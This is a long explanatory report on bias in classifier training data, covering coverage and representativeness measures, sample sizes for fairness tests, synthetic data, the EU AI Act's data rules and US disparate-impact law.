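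The number of recorded conditions is not a perfect label either. People who see doctors less often may have more undiagnosed illnesses, which would make them look healthier than they are. The researchers partly addressed this by checking laboratory results and blood pressure, which also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. They could consider any patient above the 55th percentile, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients had been chosen at random among those with similar scores, and 29.2% if the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions had been chosen from the whole population.

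The manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined costs with health, which reduced the bias by 84%. This changed the training data without adding patients or imposing a fairness constraint, but it depended on somebody noticing that spending was a poor measure of need.

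### People who receive no prediction

All these audits examine people whom a classifier has scored, but some people have too little data on record for a system to return any output about them. The economist Catherine Tucker calls this failure "algorithmic exclusion" in The Hamilton Project's *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion* (2025). Those at risk include new immigrants, people without internet access and survivors of domestic violence who use another name. Tucker argues that the forces that marginalise people offline often also leave them with few digital records.

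The usual fairness measures can fail to detect exclusion. Suppose 100 creditworthy people from each of two groups apply for a loan. The lender's system can score 95 people in one group and 60 in the other, and it approves 90% of the scored applicants in each group. An auditor who looks only at scored applicants will find equal true positive rates. But if the lender rejects everyone without a score, it approves 85.5% of the creditworthy applicants in the first group and only 54% in the second.

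When an applicant's credit file is empty, the lender needs information about that applicant, such as a history of rent payments, or a person who can assess the application in another way. Collecting more records of other people would not help. An empty file is an extreme case of the thin credit files that Blattner and Nelson studied.

One remedy for high variance is to make no decision when many models disagree, but this could increase exclusion. If the models disagree most about a small group, its members will go without a decision more often. A careful human review may then be better for them than a bad prediction, but an automatic rejection would not be. Tucker wants regulators to treat exclusion as a harm equal in importance to bias and discrimination.

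### Tracing a harm to its cause

Obermeyer and colleagues warn that without an algorithm's training data, objective and method, outsiders can only guess at why it treats groups differently. An outside test can prove that the harm exists without the company's cooperation, as *Gender Shades* did. But too few examples, biased labels and poor photographs can each produce the same gap in error rates. Telling these causes apart requires changing one while keeping the others fixed, which usually only the company can do.

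Amsterdam gave outsiders an unusually close look at Smart Check, a model it developed to flag welfare applications for investigation and trained on past investigations. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) reports that an early version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch people. The city reweighted the training data, which nearly closed the gap in tests. But in a live pilot, the model wrongly flagged Dutch people more often than non-Dutch people, and women more often than men, and the city abandoned the project.

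The reversal might have come from the new weights, from differences between the new applicants and the people in the old records, or from chance in a short trial. Separating these explanations would have required more trials on real applicants, some of whom would have been wrongly investigated.

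## What a dataset coverage requirement would have to specify

A regulator, or a company buying a classifier, could try to prevent discrimination before deployment by setting a minimum standard for the training data. The obvious standard is that the data must be "representative", a word that the EU's AI Act also uses. But the word has two senses, and data can be representative in one sense without being representative in the other.

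### Two meanings of "representative"

A sample can match the population's proportions, or it can cover every relevant part of the population in any proportions. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) reviewed 140 papers that introduced datasets at two AI conferences in 2021. At one conference, 61% of the papers described their data in terms of coverage and 14% in terms of matching proportions, compared with 84% and 31% at the other. A few papers at each conference simply asserted that their data was representative.

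They then compared the two kinds of sample using census data on 195,665 working people in California. A linear regression predicted the logarithm of each person's income from facts such as age, sex, race, education and working hours. They trained it on 156,532 people, and then on samples a fifth of that size, chosen in different ways. The parity gap in the table measures the difference between the distributions of predicted income for White and Native American people. A gap of 0 would mean demographic parity.

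| Training data | Average squared error | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| All 156,532 people | 0.791 | 0.229 |
| Sample matching the proportions of age, sex and race | 0.792 | 0.240 |
| Sample favouring people whose records resemble few others | 0.832 | 0.164 |
| Sample of people who differ from one another as much as possible | 0.799 | 0.214 |

A model trained on the matching sample was almost as accurate as one trained on five times as much data. Favouring unusual people in the sample raised the error by 5% and cut the parity gap by about a third. But when Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard applied the California models to the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the model trained on the sample favouring unusual people did better than the one trained on the matching sample in 41 of the 50 places, with an average improvement of 4%. Matching proportions is therefore a sensible aim only if the developer knows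 where people will use the classifier.

A large matching sample can also have good coverage. Native Americans were only 0.9% of the Californians, but a sample of 31,306 still included about 280 of them. A method that looks for unusual records can miss a minority whose recorded features resemble the majority's, so Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard warn against applying such methods blindly. A requirement should name the groups it is meant to protect.

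Developers can sometimes meet both aims. Survey researchers often oversample small groups and then weight each record to restore the population's proportions. This works only if someone recorded each person's chance of entering the sample. Making that record part of the requirement would add little work.

### Shares and counts

A rule about groups can set a minimum share or a minimum number. Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Bias in Data*, describe a measure of each kind. The representation rate is the size of the smallest group divided by the size of the largest:

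representation rate = min nᵢ / max nᵢ

The other measure is coverage, with a minimum count of k for each group. Suppose women make up 10% of applicants, and a company demands a representation rate of at least 0.8 and coverage of at least 100:

| Dataset | Men | Women | Matches the applicants | Representation rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 100 | Yes | 0.11, fails | Passes |
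| B | 50 | 50 | No | 1.00, passes | Fails |
| C | 555 | 445 | No | 0.80, passes | Passes |

Shahbazi and colleagues consider the representation rate the stronger guarantee. However, the owner of dataset A could meet it either by finding 620 more women or by deleting 775 men, and deleting men would add no information about women. A minimum count gives the owner no reason to delete anything. It also fits the experiments in which training on a modest number of women worked nearly as well as training on all of them.

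The usual suggestion for k is about 30, and one survey textbook recommends 20 to 50 for each minor subgroup. These are rules of thumb for estimating averages, but a classifier may need far more examples. A learning curve for the group is a better guide where the company can plot one.

### Finding the gaps

The employer with 500 male engineers and 500 female nurses would have met a requirement that only counted records by sex. Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, give a method for finding missing combinations, such as female engineers. They use the word "pattern" for a combination of values for some or all of the attributes. "Women with work experience", for example, is a pattern that leaves degrees and references unspecified. A pattern is uncovered if the number of records that match it is below a chosen threshold.

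If a dataset has no women with work experience, it obviously has no women with work experience and a degree. The method therefore reports only the broadest gaps, called maximal uncovered patterns. Blass's seven job candidates, in the version where sex matches the outcome, are a small enough table to search by hand:

| Candidate | Sex | Degree | Experience | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | Yes | Yes | No |
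| 2 | Woman | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Man | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Man | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Woman | No | No | Yes |
| 6 | Woman | No | No | No |
| 7 | Man | No | Yes | Yes |

Each attribute has two values or can stay open, so there are 3⁴ = 81 patterns. Let the threshold be one record. The search starts with the broadest pattern, which everybody matches, and works down:

- All eight patterns with one attribute, such as "has a degree", have a match.
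- Of the 24 patterns with two attributes, two have none: women with experience, and men without it.
- Of the 32 patterns with three attributes, eight are narrower versions of those two gaps, so the search skips them. Four of the other 24 have no match: a degree and a reference without experience, experience and nothing else, men with neither a degree nor a reference, and women with both.
- Of the 16 full combinations, ten fall inside gaps already found. The other six all occur.

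Six broad gaps therefore account for all 24 uncovered patterns. Blass's company would have learned from the broadest that sex and experience could not be separated in its records.

The next choice is whom to add. One person can fill several gaps, so Asudeh and colleagues repeatedly pick the kind of person who fills the most. Suppose the company wants a match for every pattern of three attributes. Twelve patterns have no match, and one person can fill at most three of them, so the company must add at least four people. The method finds four people who fill all twelve: a woman with all three qualifications, a woman with only experience, a man with a degree and a reference but no experience, and a man with no qualifications. Filling every combination of all four attributes would take ten people.

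These four additions don't determine which rule a classifier learns. If the company treats the four correctly, the rule "at least two of a degree, a reference and being a man" still makes no errors on the 11 records. A dataset can therefore cover every combination of three attributes and fail to exclude a discriminatory rule that also depends on three attributes.

Asudeh and colleagues found several thousand maximal uncovered patterns in a dataset of 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 attributes, using a threshold of 50. Most of the patterns involved five or six attributes, and fewer than 40 involved two. They also proved that finding the smallest set of additions is NP-hard, so no known method is always fast. Adding the most useful person each time gives a reasonable approximation.

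The researchers tested the idea on records of 6,889 defendants from Compas, using sex, age, race and marital status. With a threshold of ten, they found 65 maximal uncovered patterns, 19 of which involved only two attributes. The data contained only two widowed Hispanic people, both of whom had reoffended. After the researchers excluded implausible combinations, such as married people under 20, adding five kinds of people would have covered every remaining pair.

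Asudeh and colleagues trained a decision tree with 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 Hispanic women in the data to see whether a coverage gap affected its predictions. Its accuracy for Hispanic women was below 50% with none and rose as they added more, with smaller gains after about 40. Overall accuracy stayed at 76%. They took this as support for a threshold of around 30 or 40, but they tested on only 20 Hispanic women, so one changed prediction moves the accuracy for that group by five percentage points. The experiment is therefore weak support for any particular number.

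### How the burden grows

Ten yes-or-no features and two groups give 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 combinations, or cells. Putting thirty records in each cell would take 61,440 records, even if the company could choose exactly whose records to collect.

Random sampling takes many more. A cell that holds 0.2% of the population is about four times the average size, and it still needs

30 / 0.002 = 15,000

random records to yield 30 examples on average. Nearly half of such samples would contain fewer than 30. To be 95% sure of 30, the company needs about 20,000 records. For a cell that holds 0.01% of the population, the expected 30 examples take 300,000 records.

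Covering only pairs of attributes requires far fewer records. The 11 attributes, counting the group as one, form 220 pairs of values, and every record matches 55 of them. Seven well-chosen profiles can include all 220, so in principle 210 people could supply 30 examples of each pair. But in Blass's table, the discriminatory rule survived even when all triples were covered. A requirement to cover only pairs can therefore miss the combination that matters, but a requirement to cover every cell is usually impossible to meet.

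### Which combinations should count

Shahbazi and colleagues illustrate the choice with a picture of a cat. Classifiers were trained on a random set of labelled points to tell from a point's position whether it lay inside the cat's outline. When the researchers removed the training points around an ear, the classifiers drew the outline straight across the gap and missed 54% of the cat's points there, compared with under 5% overall. Removing a patch far from the outline made a difference of only about 4%.

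A gap in the data therefore matters when the correct answers within it differ from those elsewhere and can't be inferred from the rest of the data. Removing a whole demographic group often had little effect in experiments because the other groups' data gave the right answers for it. If a requirement treated all gaps alike, much of the effort to meet it would go toward collecting data on people the classifier already handles well.

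A developer can find where plausible rules disagree, even where there is no data to show which rule is correct. In Blass's example, the intended rule and the rule that gives credit for being a man disagree about only four of the 16 combinations: women with experience and either a degree or a reference but not both, and men with only a degree or only a reference. One correctly labelled person from any of these four would be enough to decide between the rules, while a hundred more people from the other 12 would not help. In practice, a developer could train several equally accurate models, list the kinds of applicants on whom they disagree, and collect data on those applicants first.

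Models trained in similar ways may all make the same mistake, so people who know the job have to add combinations of attributes that the models would not reveal. They also have to choose which attributes to record. If nobody had recorded whether patients had chest drains, a coverage check would not have revealed a shortage of X-rays of collapsed lungs without drains.

A coverage requirement should also treat the outcome as an attribute. Asudeh and colleagues leave labels out of their patterns, so a table in which the company had rejected every woman could pass. Counting qualified and unqualified members of each group separately would expose that gap. The count depends on accurate labels, though, and a company that has wrongly rejected qualified women cannot tell from its own records that they were qualified.

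### Test data needs its own numbers

Training data should rule out wrong rules, while test data should measure how often the chosen rule fails in each group. If a group's true positive rate is p and the test includes n qualified members, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If a classifier accepts 80% of a group's qualified members in a test, the standard error of that rate is 8 percentage points with 25 qualified people and 2 points with 400. The 95% confidence interval is about 64% to 96% with 25 people and 76% to 84% with 400. Only qualified members count towards these sample sizes, so if a tenth of the group is qualified, finding 400 takes about 4,000 people.

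The right size depends on the smallest gap between groups that the test should detect. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, use a standard formula for the number of people needed in each group:

N = ½ × [(z_α + z_β) / (arcsin √ε₁ − arcsin √ε₂)]²

Here ε₁ and ε₂ are the groups' error rates, and the z values set the chances of a false alarm and of missing a real gap. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting the gap, they calculated these numbers for some face recognition programs:

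| True positive rate for women | True positive rate for men | Positive cases needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 65.0% | 79.8% | 154 |
| 91.0% | 94.2% | 1,118 |
| 85.6% | 86.8% | 13,708 |

The figures assume that the tester knows in advance which group does worse. Looking for a gap in either direction takes about 23% more people. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues propose using N itself as a measure of bias, since a gap that only a very large test can detect is usually small. For a requirement, it is more useful to apply the formula in reverse and set the test size from the smallest gap a regulator considers worth catching. If that gap is 90% against 80%, the test needs 213 qualified people in each group.

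The tester also has to know who belongs to which group, which many companies don't record. *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) combines a company's records with census data. For example, a bank might know its applicants' savings and occupations, while the census gives occupation and ethnicity. The paper works out every way of joining the two that fits both sources, and calculates the fairness measure for each.

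The resulting range can be wide. Suppose 100 applicants share an occupation, 50 of them have savings, and the bank lends to exactly those 50. Based on the census, an estimated 20 of the 100 belong to a minority. If all 20 have savings, the bank approves 100% of the minority and 37.5% of everyone else. If none do, it approves 0% and 62.5%. In 25,000 simulated cases, the range that Ramineni and colleagues calculated always contained the true value, but these cases had only three yes-or-no variables. The average of the range gave the right gap in approval rates on average, but the error in individual cases had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, which is too imprecise to replace a test set in which people's groups are known.

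### Collecting or pooling real records

Targeted collection is the most direct way to fill a gap, but it is slow and expensive. Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, interviewed 30 people who had built datasets with fairness in mind. One struggled to find medical experts to label X-rays even at $75 to $100 an hour. Another spent two years downloading data by hand because the law did not allow automatic collection. Someone looking for pictures from around the world found plenty from India, Japan and the United States but few from African countries. Several said that pursuing one kind of variety, such as race, left less room for others, such as geography.

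The interviews also show how a dataset can lose coverage after collection. Filters that remove "low-quality" text can discard African-American vernacular English, and links to online images stop working over time. A developer should therefore count the records after cleaning and again before each retraining.

Records from a rare group can cost more to produce, and who pays affects whether anyone collects them. Chaintreau, Maio and Ziani (2025), in *The Cost of Balanced Training-Data Production in an Online Data Market*, modelled sellers who produce data for profit and a marketplace that requires balance between groups. In one example, a word costs $0.001 to produce in a common language and $0.003 in a rare one. Suppose buyers would pay $1,500 for a million words in the common language and $2,000 for a million in the rare one. A seller free to choose would produce only the common language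 and make $500. If it had to produce a million words in each, it would lose $500, so it would produce nothing, and speakers of both languages would be worse off.

If buyers would pay ten times as much, producing both would be very profitable. Chaintreau and colleagues found more generally that a balance rule can destroy a small market, but that its cost can become a negligible share of the total value in a large and growing one. Their model assumes that data on one group never helps another, which probably overstates the cost. Requiring a minimum count would also cost less than requiring balance. At the same prices, 100,000 words of the rare language would cost $300, which the seller could pay out of its $500 profit even if nobody bought them.

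Pooling records with other organisations avoids some of this expense, but data from a badly matched hospital has made classifiers less accurate for the patients it was meant to help. Privacy is also an obstacle, so some organisations share synthetic copies of their records instead of the originals. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) explains that this can't fully solve the problem, because anybody who gets accurate enough answers to enough simple questions about a dataset can reconstruct most people's records, even if the answers come from a synthetic copy. A copy that protects privacy therefore has to be inaccurate for some purposes. These errors are likely to matter most for small groups, because an error of ten people hardly affects a count of 10,000 but changes a count of 30 by a third.

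### Whether synthetic records add information

Developers can also use a program to generate artificial records of the missing people. The program can produce any number of records for any subgroup at little cost, so a rule that only counted records would be trivial to satisfy.

Suppose a dataset includes 30 people from a group, of whom 21 are qualified. The estimated share is 70%, with a standard error of eight percentage points. A generator fitted to those 30 people could produce 30,000 synthetic records, about 70% of them for qualified people. The standard error would then appear to be 0.3 points, but if the true share is 60%, the synthetic data would repeat the original sample's ten-point error.

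The general principle is the data processing inequality. If X is the truth about the population, D the real data and Z the synthetic data made from D alone, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) proves a matching result for Fisher information, which limits how precisely anyone can estimate an unknown quantity. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) concludes that synthetic data can help only when something from outside enters the process, such as an independent check on the records.

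Synthetic records sometimes improve a classifier even when the generator uses no outside information, because training doesn't extract everything the real data contains. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) explains the benefit as lower variance in exchange for more bias. The generator smooths out accidents in a small sample but adds its own systematic errors, which generating more records does not reduce.

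Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, measured how much this helps. They proved that with a perfect generator and unlimited data, adding synthetic records is equivalent to reweighting the real ones. They then simulated one group with 2,000 positive cases and another with 1,000, each with 3,000 negative cases, and trained a logistic regression. They generated synthetic records with SMOTE, a simple method that creates points between neighbouring real records. For the last two rows of the table, they searched for the amounts of synthetic data that gave the smallest gap on held-back real records without losing much accuracy.

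| Training data | Gap in true positive rates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.280 | 61.9% |
| Balanced by reweighting | 0.236 | 73.5% |
| Balanced with synthetic records | 0.214 | 75.6% |
| Reweighted by the amounts the search chose | 0.167 | 73.1% |
| Synthetic records in the amounts the search chose | 0.145 | 75.3% |

Using synthetic records instead of weights narrowed the gap by about 0.02. Choosing the amounts by search instead of balancing everything narrowed it by about 0.07 with either method. Most of the improvement therefore came from deciding which records should count more. The results became unstable when the researchers cut one group to a few dozen people, so the method was least reliable for very small groups, where a coverage rule would matter most.

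A generator that has learned from other data can add real information. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, adapted a general image generator to produce chest scans for a requested sex and age, with or without COVID-19. They made 40,000 synthetic images, divided equally among these combinations, and used them to train classifiers. The scores below are Matthews correlation coefficients for ten groups defined by sex and age. A score of 0 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

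| Training data | Average score | Worst group's score |
|---|---|---|
| 58,499 real images | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| The same, mixed with synthetic images | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 500 real images, mixed with synthetic images | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Synthetic images first, then 585 real ones | 0.81 to 0.83 | 0.52 |

The hundredfold saving in real data that Ibrahim and colleagues report for the last result does not count the 62,829 other real scans used to train the generator. With those included, the whole process used more real images than the classifier in the first row. A hospital with only 585 images could not reproduce the result alone. It could use the researchers' published generator, which was trained on scans of other hospitals' patients. That would be a form of pooling, and it may be valuable.

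The order of training clearly mattered, since nearly the same images gave a much better result when the real ones came last. Balanced synthetic images also did better than those in the original proportions at every amount of real data. It is less clear whether the generator produced the age groups requested. A separate program recognised the requested age group in only 33% to 37% of the images, compared with 20% for guessing, although that program may have been poor at judging age.

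The benefits were smaller in tests of chest X-ray classifiers. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025), training first on synthetic images improved accuracy in every demographic group. It narrowed the gap between groups defined by sex and age by 25%, 20% and 5% in three datasets, though the margins of error before and after overlapped in each.

Ibrahim and colleagues also used synthetic scans as test data. They checked whether a synthetic test or a small real test came closer to the score from a much larger real test. For groups with fewer than 1,500 real test images, the synthetic test was closer, with an average error of 0.08 against 0.18 for the small real test. For larger groups, the small real test was closer, with an average error of 0.07 against 0.18 for the synthetic test. The comparison favours the synthetic test, because the large real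 test included many of the scans used to train the generator. Synthetic tests could help an auditor decide which groups to examine first, but they are poor grounds for certifying a classifier.

None of this helps much with a combination that nobody has observed. If a generator trained only on male engineers and female nurses produces a female engineer, the training records are consistent with either label for her. A developer could copy every male engineer's record and change only the sex, which would train the classifier to ignore sex. That may be right, but it relies on the developer's belief that sex is irrelevant to the job, and the copies are not evidence for that belief.

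### A requirement for one employer

Suppose this employer expects 2% of its future applicants to be female engineers, a quarter of them qualified. A workable requirement for its classifier could read:

- The training data includes at least 30 people for each combination of sex, job and outcome, and more if the error for that combination is still falling as the data grows.
- The test data includes at least 213 other qualified people of each sex in each job, so that a gap between 90% and 80% would show.
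- Only real people count towards these numbers, after cleaning. The developer reports synthetic records separately and says what data trained the generator.
- The developer records how it selected people, and adds examples wherever equally accurate models disagree.
- If a combination falls short, the classifier makes no decisions about the applicants concerned.

Qualified female engineers are 0.5% of applicants, so the employer would have to sample about 6,000 applicants at random to get the 30 needed for training, and 42,600 to get the 213 needed for testing. If it sampled only female engineers, it would need about 120 for training and 852 for testing. It would also have to assess them with something like a work test, because its records don't show how well the people it rejected would have done the job.

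Testing would therefore take about seven times as many female engineers as training. If the employer could find only 132 for the test, about 33 of them would be qualified, and the test could reliably detect only a drop as large as one from 90% to 60%. The employer would then have to accept that weaker test or have people assess female engineers without the classifier.

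## Legal duties on training data and proposals for shared datasets

No law in the European Union or the United States sets a minimum number of records for each group, such as the 30 training records and 213 test records in the employer's requirement. The EU's AI Act comes closest because it regulates training data directly, but those rules will not apply until December 2027. American law mostly regulates how a finished classifier treats people. Blass thought punishing companies for bad outcomes would not give their engineers the data they lacked, and proposed that a third party collect it for all the companies.

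### What Article 10 asks for

The AI Act's data rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include many that affect employment, credit, education and welfare. The rules apply to the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The organisation that uses the system is called the deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the EU AI Act's data rules as amended in July 2026. Data for training, validation and testing must be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as free of errors and gaps as possible. Their statistical properties must also suit the people or groups on whom deployers will use the system. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67* shows that the Act's preamble applies the same standard to labels.

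The article does not define "sufficiently representative", so it could mean that the data match the population's proportions or that they cover each group adequately. The article's reference to groups favours coverage. The standard also depends on the system's intended purpose, and a provider may meet it with a combination of datasets, so it can fill a gap in one with records from another.

The rest of the article is mostly about procedure. Several of its duties match defects that have caused discrimination in real or invented cases:

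| Paragraph | What the provider must do | A defect this could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 2(d) | State what the data are supposed to measure | Medical costs standing in for medical need |
| 2(e) | Assess whether enough suitable data is available | Too few members of a group |
| 2(f) and (g) | Look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and prevent or reduce them | Labels that reflect past prejudice |
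| 2(h) | Identify gaps that prevent compliance, and how to address them | No female engineers in an employer's records |
| 4 | Take account of the place and setting of use | Records from a badly matched hospital |

Article 10 treats good data and bias mitigation as complements, because it requires a provider both to examine its data for gaps and to correct the biases it finds.

A weakness of the duty on gaps is that it covers only those that "prevent compliance", so a provider that considers its data sufficiently representative may conclude that it has none to report. A provider that admits to a gap it cannot fill can instead narrow the intended purpose. For example, a vendor without data on female engineers could sell its classifier only for screening nurses, which would be a good result if employers respected the limit.

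### Using sensitive data to correct bias

A provider needs to know people's ethnicity to compare ethnic groups, but EU data protection law generally forbids companies from processing such information. The AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and moved this exception from Article 10 into a new Article 4a, which already applies so that providers can prepare.

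The exception concerns "special categories" of data. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* notes, these include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade-union membership, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list. An employer that wants to know whether its classifier is unfair to women needs only an ordinary legal basis for recording sex, but one that wants to check for ethnic discrimination has to meet all the conditions of Article 4a:

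- The work must be impossible to do effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
- The provider must limit reuse of the data and protect it with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people may have access, and the provider must document it.
- No other party may receive or see the data.
- The provider must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
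- Its records must explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

The first condition requires a judgement about methods. A provider could argue that it needs real records with known ethnicity because synthetic test data and estimates from census data are imprecise.

If a provider deletes its sensitive data after successfully correcting a bias and a new bias then appears in use, as one did in Amsterdam's welfare pilot, the provider has to collect the data again to investigate. The ban on sharing also makes it hard to give the data to an outside auditor.

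The amendment extends the exception to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk, but does not oblige those it newly covers to look for bias. The Commission had wanted to require only that the processing be necessary, but according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the legislators restored the test of "strict necessity". Mondaq reports that EU data protection authorities had warned against lowering the protection of fundamental rights. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the European digital-rights network EDRi, still lists sensitive data among the areas where the final law "weakens or complicates" safeguards.

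### Delayed rules and unfinished standards

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending law was published on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities.

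A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the rules apply can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. The amending law's preamble does not settle whether retraining on new data counts as a significant change. If it does, a provider might avoid improving its data in order to keep the exemption.

Technical standards will define "sufficiently representative" in terms a company can check. Following a standard is voluntary, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that does so is presumed to comply with the law once the Commission has approved the standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

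By early December 2026, the Official Journal had cited only one standard for the EU AI Act. That standard covers quality management and was cited on 14 October (Napolitano, 2026, *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*). The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft and opened for public comment in October. A separate standard on datasets, prEN 18284, is meant to define measures of representativeness.

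Under the draft on bias, a provider would start from the characteristics in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as sex, ethnic origin and disability, and identify the groups at risk. For each risk, the provider would choose a fairness measure, justify the choice and set the largest acceptable error before testing. It would record these decisions in a "bias profile" in the system's technical documentation. The draft would require tests of the data and the system's outputs, but only recommend tests of the system's real-world effects.

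Napolitano also reports that the draft puts the burden of proof on the provider, which has to show that a system is acceptable. This could matter more for small groups than any definition of "representative". Suppose a provider tolerates a gap of ten percentage points in true positive rates, and its classifier accepts 80% of qualified people in two groups. With n qualified people from each group in the test, the standard error of the measured gap is

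√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / n)

An ordinary test checks whether the data proves that a gap exists. With 25 people per group, it will usually detect no gap, even if the classifier is unfair. An acceptability test checks whether the data rules out a gap above ten points. With 25 people per group, the margin of error is about 19 points, so the classifier fails even if the measured gap is zero. It can pass only with at least 87 qualified people in each group. If the final standard requires an acceptability test, it will implicitly set a minimum group size.

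The provider could avoid much of that burden by tolerating a larger gap, since a tolerance of 20 points would require only 22 people per group. The provider's freedom to choose the tolerance therefore matters as much as its freedom to choose the fairness measure. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, also summarizes the draft as covering bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" according to their own specification, which gives companies a large say in what counts as bias.

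Outsiders will find it hard to challenge these choices because, as Napolitano points out, most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own compliance and only the authorities will be able to see the bias profile. The standards process has drawn similar criticism. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure in which the European standards bodies let AI standards skip the final vote after a successful consultation and left comments for the next version. They still put the quality management standard to a vote, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows that the issue was still open in late November.

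### American law looks at outcomes

The United States has no general counterpart to Article 10. A company may train a hiring or lending classifier on any data it lawfully holds, and its liability depends mainly on how the classifier treats people.

The doctrine of disparate impact matters most here, because a classifier can discriminate through proxies. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop relying on it as far as the law allows. In September the EEOC, which enforces employment law, told its staff to close complaints based on disparate impact alone. The Justice Department removed the doctrine from its rules for recipients of federal money in December, and the Education Department dropped it for schools months later.

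Rejected applicants can still sue over disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, in 1991. In 2025 a federal judge in California let applicants over 40 join a similar age-discrimination claim against Workday, which sells screening software. But a rejected applicant rarely knows how a classifier scored the other applicants, and the EEOC has withdrawn from the cases in which it could have demanded those records. The federal government would also be unlikely at present to enforce a legal duty to search for less discriminatory models.

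States and cities have gone further, though few of their laws concern training data. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected attribute. California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, make a company's bias testing relevant when someone sues it. They also require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, which could help a plaintiff identify a classifier's training data.

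New York City requires a yearly independent audit of automated hiring tools that compares selection rates by sex and ethnicity. The auditor may leave out of the comparison any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, because rates for small groups are unreliable. But in an audit of 10,000 applicants, the exemption could cover a group of 199 people, which is large enough to reveal a serious problem.

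Colorado came closest to the European approach. Its 2024 act would have required developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, and to tell their customers how they had checked training data for suitability and bias. The legislature postponed the act in 2025 and replaced it with a narrower one in 2026, before its requirements had applied to anyone. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and criticised Colorado's 2024 act by name.

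### Why Blass doubted that lawsuits would prevent discrimination

Blass expected American plaintiffs to struggle even when disparate impact law was stronger. Someone who never saw a job ad has no obvious way of knowing, and it is unclear whom a court should compare with the people who did see it. A company can also argue that its classifier is a business necessity because nobody could target ads to billions of users by hand. A claim of unequal treatment may therefore fail because the system is too neutral, even if the system is not biased enough to support a claim of unequal outcome.

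Changes to the law could remove some of these obstacles. Blass thought the most promising was the legal scholar Stephanie Bornstein's theory of "reckless discrimination", which would make employers liable for ignoring a well-known risk of bias and failing to take established steps against it.

But the main objection would remain that a threat of punishment prevents harm only if the people threatened know how to avoid it. Engineers with poor data may take every precaution and still train a discriminatory classifier, and they may not find out until it is in use. Blass thought a company that then lost a lawsuit would have two bad options: keep using the system on other people, or scrap it and start again, perhaps with the same inadequate data.

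Facebook's later history supports only part of this argument. The US housing department charged the company with discriminatory advertising in March 2019, and the company, now called Meta, settled in June 2022. The civil penalty was $115,054, the legal maximum but a trivial sum for Meta. But Meta also had to build a system that compares the people who see a housing ad with the people eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery to bring the two groups closer together. Under the settlement's targets, the difference should be no more than 10% by sex for about 92% of ads, and by estimated ethnicity for 81%. An independent reviewer checks the results.

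The settlement let Meta keep running the classifier but required the company to correct its effects. The correction did not depend on richer training data. The settlement came more than three years after the charge, and the new system did not start until 2023.

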